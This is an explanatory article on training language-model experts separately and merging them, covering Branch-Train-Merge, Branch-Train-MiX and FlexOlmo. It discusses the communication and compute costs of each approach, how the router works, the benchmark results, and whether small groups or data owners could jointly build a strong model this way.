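# Training expert models separately as a way to build AI collaboratively

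## What does it mean to train experts separately?

Training experts separately means that several groups each train one part of a language model on their own machines and data, with little or no contact during training, and join the parts afterwards. Each part is an expert in one domain, meaning one kind of data or skill, such as law, Danish or mathematics. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of training as embarrassingly parallel, a programmer's term for work that divides into jobs that don't need to communicate with one another while they run. By contrast, a large model is usually trained on hundreds or thousands of chips that communicate constantly.

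### One training step

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a "7B" model has about 7 billion of them. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that come next in the training text.

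The usual score for this is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many chips, divides a training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and makes predictions. The backward pass computes the gradient, which has one number for each weight, showing how fast the prediction error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The update then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Hugging Face puts the usual batch at 4 to 60 million tokens, so a run on a trillion tokens takes about 17,000 to 250,000 steps.

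A batch of that size is far too large for one chip to process at once. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from a different slice of the batch. These gradients differ, so if each chip applied only its own, the run would end with many slightly different models. The chips therefore average their gradients before every update, which keeps the copies identical.

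Engineers reduce the time chips spend waiting on communication by sending the gradients of some layers while the chips are still computing the rest. Even so, Hugging Face's benchmarks show throughput dropping once the number of chips grows large enough. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) calls this frequent exchange of gradients the main bottleneck in spreading training over more chips, and adds that a single failed chip can halt the whole run.

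### The same exchange over a home connection

Suppose the participants are in different towns and have ordinary internet connections. A gradient holds one number per weight. In the common 16-bit format each number takes two bytes, so the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model come to 14 gigabytes, or 112,000 megabits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives about 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, one participant would need about 31 minutes to send the gradients for a single training step, not counting the time to receive anything back.

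For *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, or 250,000 steps. At 31 minutes a step, the uploads alone would take almost fifteen years. Their cluster of 512 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips finished in three days, at about one step per second. Larger models would take even longer to train over home links. Epoch AI calculated that naive sending would take 5,000 years for a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, using 32-bit numbers and counting traffic in both directions.

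A participant who trains an expert separately uploads nothing until the expert is finished. Shi and colleagues trained each of their experts on a further 50 billion tokens. At the same batch size, that takes 12,500 steps, and a participant who had to share every gradient would spend about nine months uploading. The weights of a finished 7-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, also come to 14 gigabytes, but the participant uploads them only once, which takes half an hour.

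The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of separate training, because no serious project sends raw gradients over a home link at every step. Groups that train one model across the internet compress what they send and use periodic synchronisation, combining their updates only every so many steps. This greatly narrows the gap, but some of it remains because the participants must still communicate throughout the run.

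### Copy, train, merge

Participants start with copies of the same seed model, which has already been trained on broad text. Each participant turns their copy into an expert by training it further on one domain, with the same next-token objective. They can work at different times and on different kinds of hardware, and a machine failure affects only one expert. Someone then merges the finished experts into one system.

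The experts start from a shared seed model so that their weights can be usefully averaged. Training can arrange the same ability in the weights in many different ways, so two models trained separately from the beginning have little in common when compared weight by weight. When Li and colleagues skipped the seed phase and averaged experts that shared only a random starting point, perplexity was in the thousands, compared with about 16 to 25 for ordinary models of the same sizes.

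There are three main ways to merge.

**Mixing outputs.** The experts stay whole. Several of them process the same text, and the system averages their next-token probabilities, giving more weight to experts whose domain the text seems to match. However, every expert in the mix has to run, which *MixtureKit* (2025), a software framework for combining models, describes as a substantial computational burden.

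**Averaging weights.** This method combines the experts into one model of the original size by averaging their corresponding weights. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single expert, but the method fails when the experts' weights have become too different. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) averaged experts, some of which had gone through a long extra stage of training on domain text. The merged model had an overall benchmark score of 6.5, compared with 31.3 for the model the team set out to improve. Without the extra stage, the merged model scored 36.9.

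A larger model combines the experts' main components side by side and adds a small component, the router, to select which of them process each token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main blocks in each. The attention block brings in information from other tokens in the text. The feedforward block then processes each token on its own, using a few very large matrices. These matrices hold most of the model's parameters. In Meta's Llama 3-70B, they hold 56 billion of the 70 billion, according to *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

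A mixture of experts is a model in which each layer holds several alternative feedforward blocks and uses only some of them for each token. *EMO* (2026) gives the standard form. The router turns the token's internal representation x into one score per block, converts the scores into probabilities p, and keeps the k blocks with the highest. Leaving aside any blocks that are always on, the output is

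y = Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen blocks,

where Eᵢ(x) is what block i computes from x. The blocks outside the top k do no work, so the model can hold many more weights than it uses at any moment.

Merging by router means filling these slots with the feedforward blocks of experts that different people trained. Sukhbaatar and colleagues average the remaining weights, including attention, over all the experts, while Shi and colleagues hold them fixed during expert training so that they stay the same in every expert. The full FlexOlmo model joins eight sets of feedforward blocks, one from the seed and seven from experts. It has only one copy of the other weights, so it totals 37 billion parameters rather than eight times 7 billion. Four of the eight blocks run for each token, which gives 20 billion active parameters, the number used to process that token.

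The word "expert" can mislead, because the blocks in an ordinary mixture of experts need not match any recognisable subject. One developer trains them all together from the start, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues point to evidence that the model uses them about equally across domains. A separately trained expert does specialise in a domain, because its owner trained it only on data from that domain.

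### Counting compute

The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A simple rule covers most cases:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the figure of 6 FLOP per weight per token for training. Passing one token through one weight takes a multiplication and an addition, so the forward pass uses 2 FLOP per weight. The backward pass computes how the error depends on the weight and on the input to that weight, which takes 2 FLOP each. For a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count.

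The rule leaves out part of the computation in the attention blocks, but it is good enough for most purposes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared it with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. The European Commission (2025) gives developers the same formula in its guidelines on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, under which their duties depend partly on training compute.

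The rule gives 6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, for FlexOlmo's seed model. Training a plain copy for another 50 billion tokens takes a twentieth of that, 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Erben and colleagues put the peak speed of an H100 at close to 10¹⁵ operations per second and say that real runs achieve 20 to 60% of it. At 40%, one machine with eight H100s would finish the copy in about eight days. FlexOlmo's own procedure takes somewhat more compute because it runs a second, frozen set of feedforward blocks alongside the expert. A university department could still run a job of that size, though it could not train the seed model.

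### Three claims that often run together

Advocates of separate training claim that it reduces communication, lets parties keep their data, and lets small parties jointly build a strong model. Evidence for one of these claims can provide very little support for another.

Training experts separately reduces communication during that training almost by definition, but merging them afterwards can bring some of it back. Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta made three copies of Llama-2 7B and trained them separately, one on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion of code and one on 42 billion of Wikipedia. They then combined the three with the original model through a router and trained the result for another 80 billion tokens on all the data sources together. Most of the training therefore ran without any exchange between the experts, but the last stage brought the data together in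 one place. This hardly matters to a company that owns all the data, but a hospital that may not release patient records could not take part.

Participants can keep their data local without training separate models. In federated learning, an older family of methods, they train one shared model and regularly send in updates, but not their data. This protects the data in the same basic sense as separate training but saves much less communication. FlexOlmo is designed to both protect data and save communication. Each owner trains an expert locally and shares only its weights, and the router needs no pooled data.

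A much bigger claim is that small parties can jointly build a strong model. Li and colleagues hoped that groups with different resources might combine their efforts into "community-authored" models. This claim could be false even if separate training eliminated communication during training and kept every document with its owner. For it to be true, the merged model would have to be better than what the best-equipped participant could make alone, or that participant would have little reason to join. The model would also have to compare well with the open-weight models that anyone can already download, and the participants would have to actually be small and independent.

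Neither *Branch-Train-MiX* nor *FlexOlmo* tests that last condition. One research team trained all the experts in each paper, and *FlexOlmo* used datasets chosen to imitate those of separate owners. By the rule above, and treating the experts as plain copies, FlexOlmo's seven experts together took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, so the seed accounts for roughly three quarters of the total. One organisation trained that seed on one large cluster before work on any expert could begin. Small groups can skip this step by starting from an open-weight model, but the strength of their model then depends heavily on what a larger developer has chosen to release.

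## Where did the idea of community-built models come from, and what did the first experiment show?

Li and colleagues expressed their hope for "community-authored" language models in August 2022, when they published Branch-Train-Merge. The idea of building models this way is slightly older than the method and came from software development.

### Models as open-source software

*A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software* (Raffel, 2021) contrasts language models with software such as Python, which a scattered community has corrected and extended for decades. A pretrained model usually stays as its developer released it until a better one replaces it. Training one is also expensive, and Raffel cites an estimate of $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3. He says that small teams inside rich companies therefore made most of the popular models, while other researchers had no part in designing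 them.

Open-source developers rely on tools that let strangers work on the same program. A contributor proposes a small change, called a patch, and the maintainers run automatic tests before they accept it. If two people change the same lines in incompatible ways, they create a merge conflict, which someone has to resolve.

Raffel looked for equivalents in machine learning. Ordinary training changes every weight at every step, so a patch would be very large, but he and his co-authors had found that updating as few as 0.5% of a model's weights could give similar performance. To merge two contributors' changes, maintainers could average the weights, counting those that most affect the model's output more heavily. They could test a contribution by measuring the changed model on dozens of tasks, though Raffel conceded that doing this for every proposal might cost too much.

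He illustrated the idea with an invented model called CLAMP. A university with little computing power trains the first version, two other organisations train it further at the same time, and the maintainers merge both updates. Another group contributes a test on text from a diverse set of speakers, and the maintainers later reject a compression method because it fails that test. Even in this story, the community eventually needs a charitable donation to train a replacement from scratch, because a better architecture has been developed.

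Raffel later published a version of the essay in the magazine Communications of the ACM as *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*. It cites earlier community projects, such as the BLOOM language model, as a sign that people wanted to take part but lacked mature tools. *Git-Theta* (2023) introduced one such tool, which extends the version-control program Git so that it tracks changes to a model's parameters and can merge them automatically.

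The analogy with software is weak in one respect, because a reviewer can see what a line of code does and who wrote it, but nobody can review a matrix of weights that way. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected data on 1.12 million models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found discussion comments or proposed changes on only 8.5%. Their count leaves out conversations on sites such as Discord and Reddit, and most of these models were probably never meant as joint projects. The figure is therefore weak evidence about what a well-organised project could achieve, but it suggests that publishing weights isn't enough to create a community around them.

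### How a new expert joins

Li and colleagues, who thank Raffel for feedback on their paper, avoided merge conflicts by never editing shared weights. Each contribution is a complete language model, and the system is the collection of these models. This makes a contribution far larger than one of Raffel's patches, and no single change can fix a fault that all the experts inherited from the seed.

The first experts start as copies of the seed model. Once some experts exist, a new one starts from a weighted average of them:

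θ_new = Σ wᵢ θᵢ

θᵢ stands for all the weights of expert i, and wᵢ sets how much that expert counts. Of the options the team tried, setting wᵢ to the estimated probability that the new data belongs to expert i's domain worked best. The owner then trains the new expert on text from its own domain and adds it to the collection without changing the existing experts. Li and colleagues expected later experts to need less training because they inherit some of what the earlier ones learned.

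When someone uses the system, it mixes the experts' predictions:

p(next token | text) = Σ pⱼ(next token | text) × P(domain j | text)

The first factor is expert j's own prediction. The second is the probability that the text belongs to domain j, and it comes from Bayes' rule:

P(domain j | text) ∝ pⱼ(text) × P(domain j)

An expert therefore gets more weight the better it predicts the text so far. Suppose a text opens with a few sentences about a court appeal, and a legal expert gives those sentences three times the probability that a medical expert does. If the system starts by weighting the two equally, their weights after those sentences are 0.75 and 0.25. If the legal expert then gives "judge" a probability of 0.40 as the next word and the medical expert gives it 0.04, the mixed probability is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.31.

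In the experiments, Li and colleagues estimated the starting preference P(domain j) from 100 sequences of sample text for each test domain and then kept it fixed, so it was not neutral. A user would need a sample of the relevant kind of text in advance. The basic method also runs every expert on the text just to work out the weights.

### The eight-domain experiment

The first test used eight training domains, which the team defined by where the text came from: news sentences, news articles, web pages, Reddit comments, Amazon reviews, US court opinions, and research papers in medicine and in computer science. Eight further domains, including computer code, tweets and legal contracts, served only for evaluation. Li and colleagues trained models at four sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and gave the experts and the ordinary model the same budget of training updates. Half of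 the experts' budget went to the shared seed. These are the perplexities at the largest size, where lower is better:

| Model | Training domains | New domains | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, joint training | 14.2 | 18.4 | 16.3 |
| Eight domain experts, outputs mixed | 13.0 | 16.3 | 14.6 |
| The same without a seed phase | 13.3 | 17.8 | 15.6 |
| Eight experts on randomly split data | 17.4 | 20.4 | 18.9 |

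A drop from 16.3 to 14.6 means the mixture gave the correct token roughly 12% more probability on average. The experts also did better at the three smaller model sizes. The team repeated the comparison with different random seeds only at 125 million parameters, where the gap (19.8 against 22.5) was many times larger than the variation between runs.

The experts' advantage depended on their specialities, and can't be explained by their combined size alone. Together the eight experts held 10.4 billion parameters, eight times as many as the ordinary model. The random split kept the number of experts, their size and the seed procedure the same, but shuffled the data so that no expert had a speciality. The result was worse than a single ordinary model. Li and colleagues suspect that the random experts made similar mistakes, which averaging can't cancel out. A community would therefore need its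 groups to specialise in different things. Eight groups that each trained on a similar slice of general text could end up with something worse than one of them would get by training alone on the whole budget.

To avoid running several experts at once, the team also averaged the experts' parameters into one model of ordinary size. On the training domains, this model had a perplexity of 13.4, compared with 13.0 for the mixture and 14.2 for the ordinary model, so it kept about two thirds of the mixture's gain. Averaging all the experts equally gave a much worse result, 18.0. The better result required choosing the proportions for each target domain, which produced a different averaged model for each kind of text. That could suit a firm that only processes contracts, but it suits a general assistant less well because users ask about many subjects.

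Each 1.3-billion-parameter expert trained on 16 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, while the ordinary model needed 128 at once. The expert jobs could also run one after another on the same machines, and the team's shared cluster started them sooner than the large jobs. Because the experts didn't exchange gradients, training made 33% more updates per second, though the gain was only 5% for the smallest model.

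These savings apply only after the experts branch off. The largest model's seed phase used 128 GPUs at ordinary speed. Each phase had half of the updates, so a 33% speed-up in the second phase shortens the whole run by about 12%. That is modest, but the baseline ran in a cluster built for fast communication, where exchanging gradients takes far less time than over home connections.

### Sixty-four experts

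Li and colleagues then built a larger collection in stages, which is closer to how a community might grow. They added experts in batches of 8, 8, 16 and 32, starting each new batch from weighted averages of the existing experts. Each expert had 350 million parameters and trained on four GPUs. An expert in the last batch trained for just five hours, or 20 GPU-hours, which many university groups could afford.

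Training the whole collection, including the seed, took 2,565 GPU-hours. Its perplexity was comparable to that of an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model that the team had trained on all 64 domains for 6,144 GPU-hours, so the experts needed only about 42% of the computing time.

Part of the explanation is that the ordinary model's average perplexity on the individual domains got worse as the team spread the same training budget over 8, 16, 32 and finally 64 domains. Separate experts don't share one model's capacity, so adding one on chemistry doesn't change the one on law. The team didn't test an ordinary model above 1.3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much this problem would affect a larger one.

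The collection also had 22.4 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the model it matched. Most experts contributed almost nothing to any given text. On IMDb film reviews, for example, the expert on film and television reviews had a weight of 0.66, followed by the one on book reviews with 0.11. Using only the eight most relevant experts lost very little accuracy, but those eight still had 2.8 billion parameters, about twice as many as the model the collection matched. The extra compute needed for each use therefore offsets some of the compute saved in training.

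### How much training must the experts share?

A community can't divide up the seed phase as easily as the rest of the method. Li and colleagues varied the seed phase's share of a fixed total budget and report that 40 to 60% worked best overall. The experts did best on their own domains with a somewhat smaller share and on new domains with a larger one, but results changed little between 20 and 80%. Even a 10% share brought strong gains over having no seed phase.

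The seed phase matters more when the experts' weights are averaged than when their outputs are mixed. With mixed outputs, experts that started from random weights do nearly as well as seeded ones on the training domains (13.3 against 13.0 in the table), though the gap is wider on unfamiliar text. Averaging the weights fails completely without a seed phase, and it worked best when that phase took about 60 to 70% of the budget.

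The content of the seed's training data mattered less than one might expect. In tests at 125 million parameters, a seed trained on all eight domains led to an overall perplexity of 20.0. A seed trained only on JavaScript code led to 22.0, still slightly better than the ordinary model's 22.7. This is encouraging for groups that can't choose their seed, although the tests used the smallest models in the study.

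Experts may improve a stronger seed model by less. In *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) started from Meta's trained OPT models instead of training their own seed. Their experts beat ordinary further training at both 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, but by less at the larger size. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the much greater compute already used to train the larger OPT model. A community that starts from a very capable open-weight model could also see smaller gains.

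Contributors can also withdraw experts that were trained separately. When Li and colleagues removed the expert for a domain, perplexity on that domain rose by an average of 9.4 points, from 17.2, so the collection lost much of its skill there. They note that the system fully forgets a domain only if the seed never trained on it. If later experts started from an average that included the deleted one, they keep some of its influence.

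### From one team to a community

None of these experiments involved a community. One team chose the domains, prepared the data, trained the seed and trained every expert with the same architecture, vocabulary and learning-rate schedule. Nobody submitted a faulty or malicious expert or failed to deliver a promised one. The merge step does not check the experts it combines, so Raffel's question of how maintainers should vet contributions remained open. Testing participation requires outside contributors, such as the researchers who supplied the 61 existing models gathered for *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

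Li and colleagues did show that experts that never communicate after the seed phase can together outperform an ordinary model with the same training budget, which is the technical precondition for community-built models. Their experiment was small, though. Their largest baseline used 6,144 GPU-hours, while the seed of FlexOlmo, three years later, used about 37,000 on much faster chips.

The measure was also narrow, because a model with low perplexity on court opinions may still be unable to answer a legal question. Gururangan and colleagues took a first step beyond perplexity by testing the models on six text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, with eight worked examples per task. An ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 66.2% correct. A set of 16 experts with the same total training averaged 69.9% when all of them ran, 68.8% with four, and 65.4% with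 one. The experts' average advantage on these tasks therefore disappeared when running them took no more computation than running the ordinary model, although a single expert had still beaten that model on perplexity.

Their version also moved away from the community idea in how it divided the data. Branch-Train-Merge requires knowing where each document came from, and large web collections often lack that information. Gururangan and colleagues therefore had a program sort the documents into groups with similar vocabulary, and trained up to 128 experts on those groups. Automatic sorting helps an organisation with one huge collection of text, but independent groups would mostly not need it, because they would be joining to contribute data they already have.

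Sukhbaatar and colleagues ran a tougher test, comparing methods at 7 billion parameters on benchmarks for mathematics, code, knowledge and reasoning. The seed model, Llama-2 7B, averaged 40.7. Branch-Train-Merge raised this to 43.4, but ordinary joint training reached 44.5, and a version of Branch-Train-Merge with a learned router reached 47.9. The comparison is somewhat unfair to plain Branch-Train-Merge because the other two methods also included a final stage of training on pooled data. Still, it scored only 26.9 on knowledge questions, well below the seed model's 37.4, even though the seed was one of its four experts. The system picked experts by comparing the words in a question with those in each expert's training data, and it evidently often picked badly.

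Mixing whole outputs can also give worse results than a good expert gives alone. When Shi and colleagues compared FlexOlmo with earlier merging methods, Branch-Train-Merge was the best of the earlier methods, with an overall score of 47.6 against FlexOlmo's 52.4. But it scored only 23.1 in mathematics, less than half the 53.1 that the collection's mathematics expert scored by itself.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues instead see the main drawback as the lack of a single model at the end. Developers turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A collection of complete models has no single set of weights to train this way. Averaging the experts' weights would produce one, but the averages that worked well were specific to a domain.

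Since Branch-Train-Merge came out in 2022, work has largely moved to routers that choose among experts inside one model. The compute needed to run several complete models is a good reason for the change. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) compared the three approaches for experts with small sets of added weights. It found that mixing outputs beat averaging weights but took more compute to run, and that routing did better than both for a reasonable amount of extra compute.

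## Can organisations build one model without pooling their data?

The final stage of training in Branch-Train-MiX requires one party to hold all the experts' data, which excludes any organisation that isn't allowed to share its data. In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' work, this stage took 23% of the compute used after the seed model was trained.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues give two reasons for the final stage. The router is new, so it hasn't learned which expert suits which token. The attention weights are averages of weights that changed separately, so they probably don't work as well as trained ones. The experts' feedforward blocks need little further training. When the team froze them during a shortened final stage, the average score over five tests was 34.7, compared with 34.6 when the blocks could change. The pooled data is therefore mainly needed to train the router and repair the shared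 weights, and a method without pooling has to do both another way.

Public text didn't work well as a substitute for pooled data. Shi and colleagues used Branch-Train-MiX to merge three experts with the seed model, then trained the merged model only on public data. It averaged 40.0 on 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the seed alone and 43.4 for mixing the models' outputs.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released FlexOlmo in July 2025. FlexOlmo avoids the stage that needs pooled data by changing how the owners train their experts. The attention weights stay identical across the experts, so they don't have to be reconciled afterwards, and each expert comes with its own part of the router.

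### Training beside a frozen anchor

Every owner starts from the same seed model, which Shi and colleagues call the public model because they trained it only on public web text. In each layer, the owner adds a copy of the feedforward block next to the original. The owner then trains on its private data, updating only the copy and the part of the router that belongs to it. The original block and the attention weights stay frozen.

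The frozen block serves as an anchor. During training, the layer outputs a weighted mix of the two blocks, so the new block learns to supplement the anchor's output. All owners use the same anchor and the same attention weights, so each new block learns to work with parts that will remain after the merge. Plain copies are not constrained in this way, and when Shi and colleagues trained them on separate data, the copies moved too far from the seed and from one another to merge well.

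### Assembling the router from separate rows

The router of a FlexOlmo layer is a matrix with one row for each feedforward block. To score block i for a token, the router multiplies the token's internal representation x by that block's row rᵢ and adds a fixed number bᵢ, the bias:

sᵢ = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

As in any mixture of experts, the router turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to weight the outputs of the top k blocks. The developer of an ordinary model trains the whole router matrix at once on all the data, whereas each FlexOlmo data owner trains one row locally. Merging the router then only requires stacking the rows.

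An owner's row starts as a rough description of the owner's data. To create it, Shi and colleagues took 1,000 documents from each source, used an existing model called GritLM-7B to convert each document into a list of numbers (an embedding), and averaged the embeddings. The owner then trains the row together with the new block, while the anchor's row stays frozen.

In effect, each owner trains its row to distinguish tokens that belong with the owner's data from tokens that belong with general text. The merged router has to choose among all the blocks at once, so the owners' scores must be comparable. The anchor's row must therefore stay fixed, because if each owner adjusted it too, their scores would be on different scales.

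Even with a common standard, no owner ever compares its expert with another owner's. A medical expert's row has learned to separate medical text from general text, so it may also score a legal text highly because legal text isn't general either. The bias is meant to correct for this. It is zero for the anchor and negative for every other block, so an expert has to outscore the anchor by a margin. Because the bias is applied during training, a row has to match its own data more closely to reach that margin.

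To illustrate the effect, suppose a token from a contract is represented by only two numbers, x = (2, 1), instead of the 4,096 in FlexOlmo. The router may use two of three blocks, and the bias is −0.5.

| Block | Row | Row · x | With bias | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Legal expert | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| Medical expert | (0.2, 1.0) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

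The router would choose the legal and medical experts without the bias, but the bias makes it choose the anchor instead of the medical expert. The layer's output is therefore 0.46 times the legal expert's result plus 0.28 times the anchor's.

The owners can also improve the router after the merge without showing anyone their data. Each owner searches the public training data for documents that resemble its own. Shi and colleagues trained a small classifier on 250,000 private and 250,000 public documents to tell the two apart, then picked the public documents it rated most likely to be private. These documents amount to far less than 1% of the owner's data, which is too little to train an expert but enough to adjust a router. Whoever maintains the merged model then tunes only the router's rows, using these documents and other public text. Shi and colleagues used 5 billion tokens for this step.

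The choice of look-alikes reveals some information about an owner's data. If an owner submits a list of public documents about kidney disease, the others can guess that its own files cover the same subject. This would hardly matter to most owners, because they would presumably advertise their speciality anyway.

### Seven simulated owners

One laboratory prepared all seven "closed" datasets, and no hospital, bank or publisher took part in the experiments. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to extract news and creative writing from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and left both kinds of text out of the seed's training data. The code came from StarCoder, a public collection, and the academic papers were open-access. The other three datasets were mathematical web pages, digitised educational PDFs and Reddit posts. The datasets ranged from 9.9 billion tokens (Reddit) to 202 billion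 (creative writing).

These are reasonable stand-ins for testing whether the merge works technically. News sites increasingly close their archives, and Reddit restricted access to its data in 2023. But the simulated owners' experts were unusually easy to combine, because their datasets didn't overlap and the small classifier distinguished each dataset from general web text with over 95% accuracy. Two hospitals' records would be much more similar, and the experiments don't show how the router would choose between experts trained on them.

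Unlike real owners, the team could also shape the data with the tests in mind. It selected Reddit forums by searching with queries adapted from the test questions of MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It then had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts as exam questions in formats modelled on MMLU. In a separate experiment, the rewriting raised an earlier model's MMLU score from 62 to 66. Some of FlexOlmo's improvement on MMLU may therefore come from data tailored to it, although a smaller version without the Reddit expert also improved, from 57.0 to 59.9.

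In August 2025, Ai2 (2025) was still inviting organisations with sensitive data to become the first partners.

### Where the gains fall

With all eight sets of blocks, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. It scored 51.3 without the optional router tuning. In the table, "outputs mixed" refers to Branch-Train-Merge, and "best plain expert" means the highest score from any of the seven plain copies of the seed, each trained further on a single dataset.

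| Test | Public model | Best plain expert | Outputs mixed | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Math2) | 8.2 | 53.1 | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Writing code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 17.2 |
| Continuing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 35.7 | 45.6 | 44.3 | 46.4 |
| Questions on scientific papers | 48.1 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 54.3 |
| Continuing news articles | 76.0 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
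| Exam questions (MMLU) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| Nine multiple-choice sets | 68.7 | 64.7 | 68.7 | 70.8 |
| Average of all 11 groups of tests | 42.4 | 41.8 | 47.6 | 52.4 |

The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 41% over the public model, but these averages show a gain of 24%, from 42.4 to 52.4, and the smaller test with four datasets shows 30%. Shi and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 41%. Their figure of 10.1% over output mixing does match the averages.

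About half of the ten-point gain comes from mathematics and code, two subjects in which the public model could do almost nothing. Without them, the average still rises from 50.8 to 56.7, but a separately trained expert evidently helps most where the public model is weakest. General knowledge improved much less, with MMLU rising by 4.5 points.

Shi and colleagues also applied the method to a stronger seed, already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They added one expert for mathematics and one for code, and compared the result with OLMo-2 7B, which Ai2 had made from the same starting point with the same amount of further training. FlexOlmo averaged 52.8 and OLMo-2 49.8. The largest difference was again in mathematics (51.0 against 42.6), while MMLU scores differed by only 1.5 points. FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much compute to run, so part of its lead may come from its larger size.

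Whether a data owner benefits from joining depends on how the merged model compares with what the owner could train alone. Each of the seven plain experts scored below the public model on average, because training on one kind of text made them worse at other tasks. The code expert's MMLU score fell to 29.5, close to the 25 expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Sewon Min, who led the research, told Ai2 that the merged model would be better than anything a single owner could have trained. That was true of average scores, but in mathematics, code and poetry, the plain expert for that subject beat the merged model. A firm that only wants help with code would have done better on these tests by using its own expert alone, while the news owner gained three points on news by joining.

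For text from a given domain, the router tended to activate the matching expert, as intended, but it often activated the anchor too, and the combination varied from layer to layer. MMLU scores rose as the team increased the number of blocks used per token to four, then levelled off. Shi and colleagues credit this layer-by-layer mixing for the advantage over methods that choose among whole models.

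### What does it cost to keep the data apart?

To measure how much training the experts separately reduces performance, Shi and colleagues also trained ordinary mixtures of experts on all the data together. They made this comparison only in a smaller setting with four datasets: public text, mathematics, educational text and code.

| Model | Average on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo without the coordinating anchor | 38.8 |
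| Outputs mixed | 43.4 |
| Joint training, equal compute | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, all the data and twice the compute | 51.5 |

Jointly training a mixture of experts took about twice as much compute per token as FlexOlmo's method. At equal compute, the joint model therefore saw half the data, and FlexOlmo scored slightly higher. The joint model trained on all the data scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo, with its largest leads in code (27.0 against 17.3) and difficult reasoning (54.4 against 47.1). FlexOlmo achieved about three quarters of that model's improvement over the public model. Some of the remaining gap comes from the extra compute and some from keeping the data apart, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

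The lead of 1.5 points at equal compute is too small to support a strong conclusion. The team used 100 questions for each subtask in this setting, compared with 1,000 in the larger one, and reported no error bars because repeating the training runs would have cost too much. A score of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points. Averaging over dozens of subtasks reduces that error considerably, but it doesn't remove the variation between training runs. The results suggest that separate training was roughly as good as joint training for the same compute, and clearly worse than joint training with no limit on data or budget.

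The anchor is the most important component of the method. Removing the coordinated training lowered the merged model's score from 46.7, measured without router tuning, to 38.8, barely above the public model. The mathematics score fell from 51.5 to 19.3. A plain mathematics expert scored 50.4 by itself, so the training had produced the skill, but the merged model could no longer use most of it.

The other components contribute less. Removing the bias lowered the average from 46.7 to 45.8, and doing this and also starting the rows from random numbers lowered it to 44.4. Shi and colleagues report that rows with random starts became very similar, which makes it hard for the router to distinguish between the experts. Taking the starting rows from the seed's own internal representations instead of from GritLM-7B gave 43.5. That is lower than the version with random rows and no bias, so it seems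 unwise to draw conclusions from differences of about a point.

### Does the anchor hold experts together well enough?

Other groups have since found weaknesses in the merge. *DistMoE* (Singha, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that process images and text, and found that experts trained FlexOlmo's way still drift from the anchor, and therefore from one another. It suggests two causes. The anchor's row never trains on public text during this process, so it may not recognise that text reliably. Also, nothing forces different owners' blocks to produce outputs of similar size, so their router scores may not be comparable. *DistMoE* describes FlexOlmo's router as tuned on pooled private data, but the tuning that Shi and colleagues describe uses only public text.

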